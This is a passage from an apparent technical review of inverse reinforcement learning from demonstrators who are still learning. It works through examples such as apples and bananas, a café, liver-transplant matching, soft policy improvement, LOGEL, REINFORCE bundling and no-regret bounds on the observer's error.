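The computation gets harder if the observer must also estimate the learning rate, α. In a task with one-step choices and a constant α, a value estimate is a weighted sum of past rewards, with weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − α as the rewards age. If α is known, the log-likelihood has a single peak in the unknown rewards, and a standard search will find it. Zhu and colleagues show that a single peak is no longer guaranteed when α is unknown, even if the rewards are known, and that finding the best fit can take exponentially long in the worst case. They restore the single peak by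 letting the weights shrink with age in any pattern. This method fitted data with known rewards about as well as the best existing methods, in much less time. It doesn't carry over directly to unknown rewards, because the unknown weights then multiply the unknown rewards. It is also hard to distinguish a high learning rate with small rewards from a low learning rate with large ones.

### Apples and bananas

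Giles and Chan's smallest example has two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to an apple and B to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes swap. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other 0, β = 2, and the observer starts out undecided.

When ε is 0.5, each action leads to either fruit half the time. A Boltzmann-rational person knows this and chooses actions at random regardless of which fruit they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about their preference, no matter how many choices they make.

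A learner has to find out. Their first choice is random too. Suppose it is A and it yields an apple. If they prefer apples, their estimate for A rises halfway to 1, and they repeat A with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If they prefer bananas, the estimate stays at zero and they repeat A with probability 0.50. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they prefer apples:

after a repeat: 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50) = 0.59

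after a switch: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.50) = 0.35

The learner who repeats A to get the apple is making a mistake, since A is no better than B, but an observer can infer from this mistake that the learner prefers the apple.

One outcome and one reaction provide little information, though. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and two choices by the learner remove about 0.04 bits of it on average, whatever the value of ε. Two choices by a Boltzmann-rational person remove about 0.69 bits when ε is zero. The learner's choices are more informative only when ε is above about 0.41.

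The calculation also assumes that people repeat a choice only because of its value. If the person perseverates with φ = 1 and a trace of just the last choice, a repeat raises the probability that they prefer apples to only 0.55, while a switch lowers it to 0.31. An observer who models the learning but leaves out φ would treat every repeat as stronger evidence of preference than it is.

### Where learners reveal more, and where they don't

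In a larger experiment, Giles and Chan built an environment with four states and three actions in which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator cannot reveal the reward. They took one reward function and made three more from it by reward shaping, which adds a term that depends on the change in some function of state. In each state the four versions gave the actions the same relative values, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaved identically under all of them. A simulated learner's behavior varied between versions, and with β = 5 the probability of the true reward approached 1 within 500 trajectories.

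A simpler version of the same effect involves only coffee and tea. One person gets a reward of 1 from either drink, and another gets 0 from either. Once they know the drinks, both choose at random. Suppose instead that both start out expecting a reward of 0 from each drink, with β = 2 and the halfway step, and try coffee first. The first person finds coffee better than expected and chooses it again with probability 0.73, while the second does so with probability 0.50. Choices made during learning can therefore give evidence about the level of reward, which is not available from choices made after learning.

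This works only because the observer knows what the person expected at the start. Someone who expects 1 and gets 1 behaves exactly like someone who expects 0 and gets 0. Outside a simulation, the observer isn't given those starting expectations.

Giles and Chan's other environments were less contrived. One was a five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4, which makes 25 candidate rewards. Moves sometimes went sideways at random. Averaged over three levels of this noise, a Q-learner was more informative than a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2, but less informative than one with β = 10. More noise made the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator less informative, as with the apples, but seemed to make the Q-learner more informative. Giles and Chan suspect that noise slows the Q-learner's learning, so the observer sees more changes in behaviour to learn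 from.

They also generated random environments with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate rewards. The Q-learner was more informative overall in every case, usually within the first 30 trajectories, although a single trajectory from a Q-learner gave the observer less information than one from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Someone who already knows the best route keeps taking it, so an observer soon has little more to learn. A learner reacts to a variety of good and bad outcomes, and each reaction gives information about a different part of the reward.

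The expert is the better demonstrator when actions have predictable results and β is high, at least in the apple example and the grid. In all these comparisons, the observer had the correct model of the human. This favours the learner, because a model of a learner has more parts to get right.

### Getting the learner wrong

Giles and Chan returned to the grid to test observers that assume the wrong model of the demonstrator. Each of the 25 rewards had a prior probability of 4%, β was 2, and the observer watched 181 trajectories. When the demonstrator was a Q-learner and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the probability the observer assigned to the true reward ended barely above 4%. The result was about as bad when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumed a Q-learner.

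For the observer who ignored learning, the early trajectories were the most misleading, and the later ones, in which the learner had nearly converged, were much easier to interpret. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting demonstrators practise before recording them, as is common. Practice helps because the likelihood is a product over trajectories, so if the observer confidently misreads the first few, later evidence has to outweigh the error.

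In another test, the observer knew that the person was learning but not exactly how. A Q-learner updates from the immediate reward and its own estimate of future reward. A different kind of learner waits until the end of the trajectory and uses the total reward it received. TD(λ) blends the two, with λ = 0 for the first and λ = 1 for the second. When the person's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the worst mismatches did about as much harm as ignoring learning altogether.

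This is encouraging, but the test varied one setting and left the rest correct. The observer still knew β, the step sizes and the starting estimates. People may also learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, and they repeat choices even without reward. Giles and Chan did not test either effect. They simulated all their demonstrators, because nobody knows a real person's true reward or learning rule to check the answer against. They leave open whether their model suits human learning.

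### When the outcomes are hidden too

Often the observer can see a person's choices but not their outcomes. For example, the observer might see a friend keep going back to a new café without knowing how good the coffee was. Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about a robot that helps someone with such choices, but it also defines the inverse bandit as the problem of inferring the payoffs from the choices alone.

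The observer now has to consider every sequence of rewards the person might have received. The likelihood is a sum over these histories:

P(a₁, …, a_T | R) = Σ Π P(a_t | earlier choices and rewards) × P(r_t | a_t, R)

The sum is over possible reward histories r₁, …, r_T, and the product is over choices. The first factor is the replay likelihood for one such history. The second is the probability of that history's rewards under the candidate R, which now specifies the probability of each reward for each option.

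Suppose the friend goes to the café three mornings in a row. The observer has two hypotheses, that the café's coffee is good 80% of the time and that it is good 20% of the time. A good cup is worth 1, and a bad cup or staying at home is worth 0. We set β = 2 and use Giles and Chan's averaging rule. The first two cups can each be good or bad, which gives four histories to consider. The third cup doesn't matter because the friend drinks it after the last choice.

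| First cup | Second cup | Chance of going back both times | Chance of these cups if 80% are good | Chance of these cups if 20% are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Good | Bad | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Bad | Good | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the third column by the fourth and adding up the rows gives a likelihood of 0.51 for the good café. Doing the same with the last column gives 0.31 for the bad one. Three visits therefore raise the probability of the good café from 0.50 to 0.62.

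The number of histories doubles with every choice and exceeds 500 trillion for 50 choices. Under the averaging rule, the observer can merge histories with the same number of good cups from each option, because they lead to the same estimates. With a constant learning rate, the estimates also depend on the order of the cups, so the observer can't merge histories this way and usually has to approximate the sum by random sampling.

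Chan and colleagues tested the inverse bandit on simulated people who chose five times among four options. Each option paid either 1 or 0, with a probability that the person didn't know. The table gives the log of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true payoffs after watching these choices. The prior scores 0, so a negative score means that watching made the observer's estimate worse than the prior.

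| How the simulated person chooses | Observer models the learning correctly | Observer assumes the person already knows the payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Balances exploration and reward optimally | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Takes the best average so far, with some random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Favours uncertain options, with noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
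| Guesses each payoff at random from current beliefs, takes the highest | 0.02 | −0.23 |

Ignoring the learning made the result worse in all five cases, and worse than useless in three. But the results in the first column also vary widely. Someone who stays after a win and shifts after a loss gambles poorly, but each choice shows what they just received, so only one history is possible. The last two strategies are so random that even an observer with the right model learns almost nothing from five choices.

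A longer record doesn't always help much either. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies an observer who knows the learner's algorithm exactly. The observer can easily rank the options, because a good learner chooses the better ones more often, but has more trouble estimating how much worse the bad ones are. The learner only gets information about an option by trying it, so the observer's typical error for that option can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of tries. The number of times a good learner tries a bad option grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Going from a thousand choices to a million doubles the logarithm, so it cuts this minimum error by only about 30%.

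Guo and colleagues also give their observer the best option's payoff, reasoning that adding the same amount to every payoff wouldn't change a natural learner's behaviour. Giles and Chan's learner, who starts out expecting zero, is an exception.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's estimates of the payoffs at each moment, rather than the true payoffs. They consider learners whose chance of picking an option rises with its estimated payoff, measured in units of the learner's uncertainty. That uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried the option, which the observer can count. An observer who knew the choice probabilities at some moment could therefore calculate the difference between the learner's payoff estimates for two options.

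One choice reveals very little about a probability, so the observer needs a way to estimate it, such as seeing several choices made from the same state of belief. Errors in that estimate also matter more as the learner settles on a choice. With one common form of the rule, mistaking a 1% chance for 2% shifts the answer more than seven times as much as mistaking 19% for 20%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring. Their experiments, like Chan and colleagues', use simulated data.

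People seem able to solve a problem of this kind. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) had 43 people watch agents choose among slot machines that dispensed snacks. The participants knew which snacks each agent liked but never saw what came out. They then played the same machines for snacks of their own. A model in which they inferred the machines' contents predicted their choices better than models in which they copied the agent, or did the reverse when the agent's tastes were opposite to theirs. In the usual IRL problem, the observer instead knows how the environment works and infers the agent's preferences.

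### Learning in liver transplantation

The best-known application to real decisions concerns who gets a donated liver. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses US records of patients registered for liver transplants between 1995 and 2020. When an organ arrives, the decision-maker picks one patient from the waiting list. The reward for a match is a weighted sum of eight features of the patient and the organ, such as age, blood-type mismatch and laboratory results. The decision-maker doesn't know the right weights and learns them from the outcomes of past matches. The observer sees the features and the matches, but not the rewards or the decision-maker's beliefs.

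Hüyük and colleagues offer two algorithms. The first assumes that the decision-maker learns by Bayes' rule. For each choice, the decision-maker draws a set of weights from their current beliefs and chooses by the exponential rule as if those weights were true. Rewards can take any value, so the sum over histories becomes an integral, which the algorithm approximates by alternating between two steps. It draws reward histories that fit the observed choices, given its current guess at the true weights and the initial beliefs. Then it adjusts the guess to make those histories and choices more probable.

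The second algorithm drops the learning rule and assumes only that beliefs change gradually. It can track from year to year what the decision-maker appears to value, but it does not estimate the true weights.

They applied the second algorithm to the real records. In 2000, two blood measurements, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), were among the least important features. Their weights rose sharply over the next decade, fell somewhat towards its end, and rose again from 2015. These changes match the history of the transplant rules. In 2002 the transplant system adopted the MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease and relies heavily on those two measurements. Exceptions to the score later became common, and in 2015 a cap limited them. The algorithm had no information about these events. Bilirubin, also part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008, for reasons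 that are less clear.

The match is good evidence that the method can date a change in behaviour, but weaker evidence about learning. A new rule changes who receives a liver even if no doctor has changed their mind about who benefits, and the algorithm behind these results contains no model of how anyone learns. Hüyük and colleagues say the method describes how people effectively behave, and they don't claim it identifies their real intentions.

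To check against known rewards, they kept the real patients and organs but simulated the decision-makers who matched them, with true weights estimated from patients' survival times. For three kinds of simulated learner who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the first algorithm's error in estimating the true weights was between 0.14 and 0.15, against 0.22 to 0.27 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. Among simulated decision-makers who did not learn by Bayes' rule, the first algorithm's advantage was still large for one who learned the true weights all at once (0.161 against 0.237), smaller for one who learned at a steady pace (0.225 against 0.266), and almost zero for one who learned for a while and then partly forgot (0.246 against 0.251).

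A simpler method is to divide the record into periods and run ordinary IRL on each. In these simulations, this method tracked changing beliefs less accurately than a single fit to the whole record did, because each period had too little data and the separate fits could not use data from other periods.

### Fitting unknown rewards to people

Recent IRL work with human data has mostly relaxed assumptions other than the one that people have stopped learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of steps people look ahead vary with the situation. Its method correctly predicted 65% of the actions of people crossing a simulated road, compared with 55% for a standard method, and 72% of the actions of people overtaking on a simulated highway, compared with 63%. But the method assumes that participants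 behave by the same rules in their last attempt as in their first.

A clinical study comes closer to the replay likelihood, though on a small scale. In *Negative valuation of ambiguous feedback may predict near-term risk for suicide attempt*, Myers, Perskaudas and colleagues (2025) gave veterans at high risk of suicide a task with four images, each of which usually belonged to one of two categories. For two of the images, a correct answer won 25 points and a wrong one brought no feedback. For the other two, a wrong answer lost 25 points and a correct one brought no feedback. No feedback could mean either a missed win or an avoided loss, and the researchers wanted to know how people valued it.

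Myers and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. They also estimated the value of receiving no feedback, so this is reward inference by replay with one unknown reward. The two known outcomes, set at +1 and −1, fix the scale. The estimated value of no feedback averaged +0.13 over the 100 sessions that were not followed by a suicidal event within 90 days, so people treated it as mildly good. It averaged −0.24 over the five sessions that preceded a suicide attempt. Five sessions are very few, and the researchers call for replication.

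The positive average could also come from perseveration, which the fitted model has no term for. Someone who tends to give the same answer to the same image will repeat it after no feedback, and the model can account for that by assigning a positive value to no feedback. No independent measure exists of how much these people valued no feedback, so the fit alone cannot show which explanation is right.

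The value people place on an outcome also depends on the alternatives. Myers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the winning and losing images came in separate blocks, and people valued no feedback negatively in the winning blocks and positively in the losing ones. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, describe a similar effect with money, where a dollar feels much better when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. They propose that people's own goals shape how rewarding an outcome is. An observer who replays someone's experience with one fixed reward per outcome would miss this, and might mistake a change in the alternatives for a change in what the person had learned.

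## Recovering reward from successive stages of a learner's policy

Suppose a commuter walked through the park on half the mornings in January and three-quarters of the mornings in March. If they were learning in between, the change suggests that they like the park. Several methods infer reward from such changes by comparing a learner's policy at successive stages, so they don't need to replay the learner's experience choice by choice.

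To infer a reward from changes in a learner's policy, the observer has to know how the learner updates, and assuming that later behaviour is better is not enough. Hüyük and colleagues tested this assumption with T-REX, a method that learns rewards from ranked examples, by ranking later transplant decisions above earlier ones. On simulated decision-makers, its error was more than 1.4, compared with 0.48 for giving all eight features the same weight. Outcomes depend on which patients arrive as well as on how well the decision-maker chooses, so later decisions can turn out worse even when the decision-maker has improved.

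### Inverting one soft improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) solved the problem for one update rule. Their learner tries to maximize reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which keeps it exploring. In each state, the bonus is λ times the entropy of the learner's policy there, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). Entropy is zero if the learner always takes the same action and highest if it chooses evenly among all of them.

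Call the learner's current policy π1. The soft value of an action is the total that the learner can expect from taking it and then following π1, including the later entropy bonuses:

Q₁(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q₁(s′,a′) − λ ln π1(a′|s′)]

E is an average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that π1 would take there. In a soft policy improvement, the learner switches to a new policy:

π2(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q₁(s,a′)/λ)

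This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that Q₁ assumes the learner will go back to its old policy after the current action. Taking logarithms gives

λ ln π2(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) + f(s)

where f(s) is −λ times the logarithm of the denominator and doesn't depend on the action. Adding f(s) to the values has the same effect as replacing the reward R(s,a) with R(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]. That is reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. So λ ln π2 is the soft value of π1 under a shaped reward, R̄, and must satisfy the same equation that Q₁ does under R:

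λ ln π2(a|s) = R̄(s,a) + γ E[λ ln π2(a′|s′) − λ ln π1(a′|s′)]

The last term is −λγ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in the next state. This divergence, KL(π1‖π2) = Σ π1 ln(π1/π2), is zero when the policies agree and grows as they move apart. Rearranging gives Jacq and colleagues' result:

R̄(s,a) = λ ln π2(a|s) + λγ E[KL(π1‖π2) at s′]

For example, suppose a commuter can take the high street, worth 1, straight to the office, or a dull street, worth 0, to a fork. From the fork, one path goes through a park, worth 2, and the other through a car park, worth 0. Let λ and γ both be 1, and suppose the commuter starts by choosing at random. At the fork, choosing at random gives an average reward of 1 and an entropy bonus of 0.69, so the dull street has a soft value of 1.69 and the high street a value of 1. After one soft improvement, the commuter takes the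 dull street with probability 0.67 and, at the fork, the park with probability 0.88. An observer can calculate a total for each route from the initial and improved policies.

| Route | True total | Total under R̄ | Total without the divergence term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dull street, then park | 2 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| High street | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Dull street, then car park | 0 | −2.10 | −2.53 |

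Under R̄, every route's total is too low by the same 2.10, so the differences between routes are exactly right. Without the divergence term, the park route would seem only 0.57 better than the high street instead of 1. The commuter undervalued the dull street because they valued it as if they would still choose at random at the fork. The divergence term corrects for this.

The correct totals depend on the layout of the streets. If the city closed the fork and ran the dull street straight to the office, R̄ would give the dull street 0.03 and the high street −1.10. A machine using R̄ would then choose the dull street, which is the worse route. Jacq and colleagues show how to avoid this in the special case where actions have predictable results and the reward depends only on the state. The observer can then separate out the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

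The observer must also know both policies exactly, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. A wrong λ rescales the whole reward.

In a task with no later consequences, the divergence term and π1 both disappear, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood. Someone choosing between coffee and tea would become Boltzmann-rational after a single soft improvement, because this kind of learner already knows exactly what each action is worth under its current policy and is learning only to plan. Hüyük and colleagues ran a version of the method on their transplant task, where each decision stands alone. This explains why its error was within 0.02 of ordinary Bayesian IRL's for all six simulated learners.

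### From policies to trajectories

Jacq and colleagues first checked the formula on a small grid where the observer knew both policies. The first policy was random and scored −19.7. The second, a soft improvement of the first, scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

An observer usually sees actions rather than policies, so the algorithm by Jacq and colleagues takes a batch of trajectories from each stage of learning and fits a policy to each batch. Each pair of consecutive policies gives an estimate of the reward that includes its own shaping term. The algorithm searches for a single reward that matches every estimate when the corresponding shaping term is added. In large environments, this search can get stuck on rewards that generalise badly, so it starts from a reward based on imitating the learner's last batch of trajectories.

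They tested this on the same grid with four kinds of simulated learner and 1,000 state-action pairs per stage. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with λ = 0.7, although the true λ was 0.3. The table compares the learner's best score with that of an agent trained on the recovered reward.

| Learner | Stages observed | Learner's score | Observer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
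| Soft value iteration, a related method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps from a uniform policy towards the best one | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. With Q-learning, the observer scored 0.34 lower than the learner, but the results varied by more than that over the ten runs, so it is fair to call this a tie. This is still the least encouraging of the four results for modelling humans, because Q-learning is the closest of the four algorithms to the models that psychologists fit to human choices. The observer also saw about 50,000 state-action pairs from this learner.

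A second set of tests used simulated robots. The learner trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of experience with a fixed policy before each update. Jacq and colleagues chose PPO partly because the observer's problem is harder when the learner updates after every action. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered reward scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one. The agents had room to improve on the learners because the learners had stopped well short of their best performance.

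The score for a one-legged hopping robot was −0.99, far worse than the learner's starting point. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. They did not test this explanation.

### Following the gradient

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) presents LOGEL, a method that assumes a different update rule. At each step, the learner moves its policy parameters θ in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Unlike soft policy improvement, such a step can make the learner worse, for instance if it is too large.

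LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the time a journey takes and whether the car crashes. The observer wants the weights, ω. Let G_t be a table showing how much the expected total of each feature would change if the learner slightly increased each of its parameters at stage t. The learner's update is then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t G_t ω

Here the learning rate α_t multiplies a gradient, not a prediction error. Writing Δ_t for the change θ_{t+1} − θ_t, the observer looks for the weights that minimise the total squared difference between Δ_t and α_t G_t ω. This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

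ω̂ = (Σ α_t² G_tᵀ G_t)⁻¹ (Σ α_t G_tᵀ Δ_t)

The sums run over the learning steps, and ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the table change places.

In the coffee example, G_t is a single number. Let the probability of coffee be 1/(1 + e^−θ), and let coffee be worth ω more than tea. At θ = 0 the person is equally likely to choose coffee or tea, and a small increase in θ raises the probability of coffee by a quarter as much, so G_t = 0.25. If α = 0.4 and ω = 1, one step moves θ to 0.1 and the probability of coffee to 52.5%. The observer divides the change in θ, 0.1, by 0.4 × 0.25 and recovers ω = 1.

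An observer who sees only trajectories has to estimate the policy parameters first, by fitting a policy to each batch. If the learning rates are also unknown, LOGEL alternates between two calculations until the results settle. With the learning rates fixed, it finds the weights by the formula above. With the weights fixed, it finds the learning rate for each step that best matches the observed change:

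α_t = max(ε, (G_t ω)ᵀΔ_t / (G_t ω)ᵀ(G_t ω))

The small number ε keeps every learning rate positive. This procedure can recover only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates gives the same predicted changes. When the policy is already optimal, the gradient is zero, so LOGEL can't recover the weights from observations that begin after learning has finished.

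Ramponi and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the weights when the observer knows the policy parameters and must estimate G_t from data. With n trajectories per stage, m learning steps, d policy parameters and q reward features, the bound is proportional to

√(dq/n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq))

Watching more learning steps shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. The second term comes from noise in the estimated gradients, and only more trajectories per stage can remove it. In the paper's grid experiments, though, it made no visible difference. Even with only five short trajectories per stage, the estimates were good once the observer had seen several steps.

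Ramponi and colleagues also compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' method on a grid with five kinds of square. LOGEL recovered the weights of all four simulated learners, including a Q-learner. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a learner that followed the gradient, and needed more steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. On the hopping robot, LOGEL found a good reward and the earlier method failed again. But LOGEL had a large advantage there, because it was given only two features to weigh, the distance moved and the size of the action, which are close to the terms in the simulator's own reward. The earlier method had to learn a reward with a neural network.

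A preliminary driving test shows how a small error in the weights can matter. A simulated car learned to enter a busy road, with penalties for time, jerky movement, driving too slowly and crashing. After normalisation, the true weight on crashing was 0.998 and LOGEL's estimate was 0.942, which Ramponi and colleagues describe as quite similar. But the true weight on time was 0.0017 and the estimate was 0.0401. As a result, avoiding a crash is worth a delay of almost 590 decision steps under the true reward but only about 24 under the recovered one.

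### When each trajectory comes from a different policy

Both methods work best with plenty of behaviour from each stage. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, consider a learner whose policy changes with every trajectory. Their observer sees only states and actions, and the reward can be any function a neural network can represent, so nobody has to choose features in advance. In exchange, they assume the learning rate is known and small.

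Their learner uses REINFORCE, a standard gradient method. After each action, it shifts its parameters by

α γ^t R(s_{t+1}) ∇ ln π(a_t|s_t)

The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so a positive reward raises the action's probability and a negative reward lowers it.

When the learning rate is small, neighbouring policies are almost the same. The method therefore groups B consecutive trajectories into a bundle and fits one policy to each bundle. It then trains a network to assign rewards that would explain the changes between bundles under the REINFORCE rule. Larger bundles contain more data, but they also mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted policy by

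4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

Here ε is the most that consecutive policies can differ, T is the length of a trajectory, |Π| is the number of policies considered, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The middle term shrinks as the bundle size B grows and the other two increase, so some value of B gives the lowest bound.

In the experiment, a simulated agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid 5,000 times, taking 15 steps each time. The observer fitted each policy to a bundle of 15 trajectories, which contained 225 state-action pairs. The recovered reward picked out the goal and the squares on the best path, and a new policy trained on it earned as much as one trained on the true reward. The first 750 trajectories were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

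However, the bound is of little use for this experiment. With γ = 0.999 and B = 15, its first term is about 56,000 times ε, but the squared error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The results also depended on the network the observer used to imitate the learner. Doubling its hidden units from 16 to 32 reduced the average score from about 58 to 47.

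### Applying these methods to people

All three papers test their methods only on simulated learners. Jacq and colleagues introduce the problem with a story about a man watching his friend learn a board game, and Ramponi and colleagues hope to study drivers learning a new circuit, but neither paper includes human data. Hüyük and colleagues had real transplant records but applied only their own method to them.

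Ramponi and colleagues cite some evidence that human learning resembles a gradient method. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) uses a form of REINFORCE, a gradient method, to model how participants adjust their threshold for making a decision. The model supports the idea of gradient steps but not of stages, because it updates the policy after every trial. The thresholds were directly observable, and each participant's varied a lot from trial to trial, which would make small changes in policy hard to detect.

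The biggest obstacle is probably the amount of data required. In the coffee example, one gradient step moved the probability of coffee from 50% to 52.5%. To detect this change at two standard errors, an observer would need about 3,200 choices before the step and 3,200 after it. The human experiments on perseveration mostly collected a few hundred choices per person in total. Bundling choices helps only if the person learns slowly, and then the observer has to wait longer for a noticeable change. The observer could also pool data across people, but only if they learn at the same speed. If half of a group has switched to coffee and half has not, the average looks like one person halfway through a gradual change.

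People also sometimes get worse because they forget or get tired. Soft policy improvement rules this out by assuming that every new policy is at least as good as the last. LOGEL is less strict, but it still treats each change as a step towards higher reward. If someone who had learned to choose coffee drifted back towards an even split, the drift alone would suggest that they preferred tea.

Perseveration would cause a subtler error, because none of the three methods has a choice trace and each would have to attribute a growing routine to reward. For the indifferent person whose routine settles at 93% coffee, Jacq and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 would give coffee a reward about 2.6 higher than tea's. Watching the policy change does not prevent this error, because a growing habit and a growing appreciation of coffee both shift the policy toward coffee.

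### Later work

Some later methods still assume a gradient learner but give the observer more information. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the observer reconstructs the reward while several agents are still learning, without influencing where they explore. However, the observer sees the agents' parameter estimates, which nobody can observe in a person.

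Other work drops the update rule and instead uses information about how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines an optimal demonstrator with several weaker ones whose degree of suboptimality is known, and finds that the weaker ones can greatly reduce the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not need the optimal one. The observer needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and the true reward stays in it as long as all the limits are correct. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal, or nearly so,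 even if nobody demonstrated anything close to that policy.

An observer could treat the stages of one person's learning as separate demonstrators. This would allow for forgetting, since each stage need not improve on the last. But the observer would have to know roughly how badly the person was doing at each stage, which is hard to judge without knowing what they want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only how quickly the learner's mistakes die away, and need neither this knowledge nor a specific update rule.

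## What can be proved when the learner's algorithm is unknown

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can infer about a learner whose update rule is unknown. They prove theorems but do not test them on people or simulated agents.

In the simplest case, the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees its reward, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The observer sees only the actions and must estimate every action's reward before each new choice.

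### Regret and three measures of error

A learner's regret after T choices is the reward they would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward they did earn:

Regret = Σ [max R(a) − R(a_t)]

Here a_t is the action at step t. If coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, every cup of tea adds 1 to the regret. A no-regret learner can make mistakes, but their regret stays below some limit f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. If f(T) = √T, for example, the regret is at most 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000.

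Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who never stops making mistakes. This learner chooses by the exponential rule with a fixed β, using reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. Here f(T) bounds the sum of the learner's estimation errors instead of the regret.

The two assumptions are incompatible unless all actions are equally good. With β = 1 and coffee worth 1 more than tea, someone who has finished learning still drinks tea on 27% of mornings, so their regret keeps growing by 0.27 a morning.

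The observer's error can be measured in several ways. R_t is the observer's reward estimate at step t, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy that a reward R implies. The observer succeeds on a given measure if its average error per step shrinks towards zero.

| Error at one step | What it measures | No-regret learner | Converging Boltzmann learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max R(a) − R(b_t), where b_t is the best action under R_t | Reward lost by acting on the estimate | Observer can succeed | Conjecture |
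| KL(π_{R_t} ‖ π_R) | Difference between the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards imply | Impossible in general | Conjecture |
| Largest difference between R_t(a) and R(a) over all actions | Error in the size of the rewards | Impossible in general | Observer can succeed |

### Copying the last choice

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer can estimate, after each choice, a reward of 1 for the action the learner just took and 0 for every other action. Acting on this estimate means copying the learner's previous choice, so the observer loses exactly what the learner lost one step earlier. The observer's first guess, made before seeing any choices, can lose at most 1, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) = √T, the average loss per step is at most 0.11 after 100 choices and about 0.01 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound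 for tasks with several states, with the number of states in place of the 1.

This estimate will identify coffee as the favourite, but it gives tea and cocoa the same reward, so it cannot help an assistant that has run out of coffee choose between them.

A cleverer observer can't do better in general. Suppose the learner chooses coffee over tea every morning. Both drinks might be worth 0.5, or coffee might be worth 1 and tea 0. The learner has zero regret in either case, and the observer sees the same choices and so must give the same estimates. The two cases differ by 0.5 for each drink, so an estimate's errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.5. Over T mornings, the total error is therefore at least T/4 in one of the cases, and the average error doesn't converge to zero. The two cases also imply different Boltzmann policies, so the same argument rules out success on the KL measure.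 With β = 1, for example, the policy chooses coffee 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

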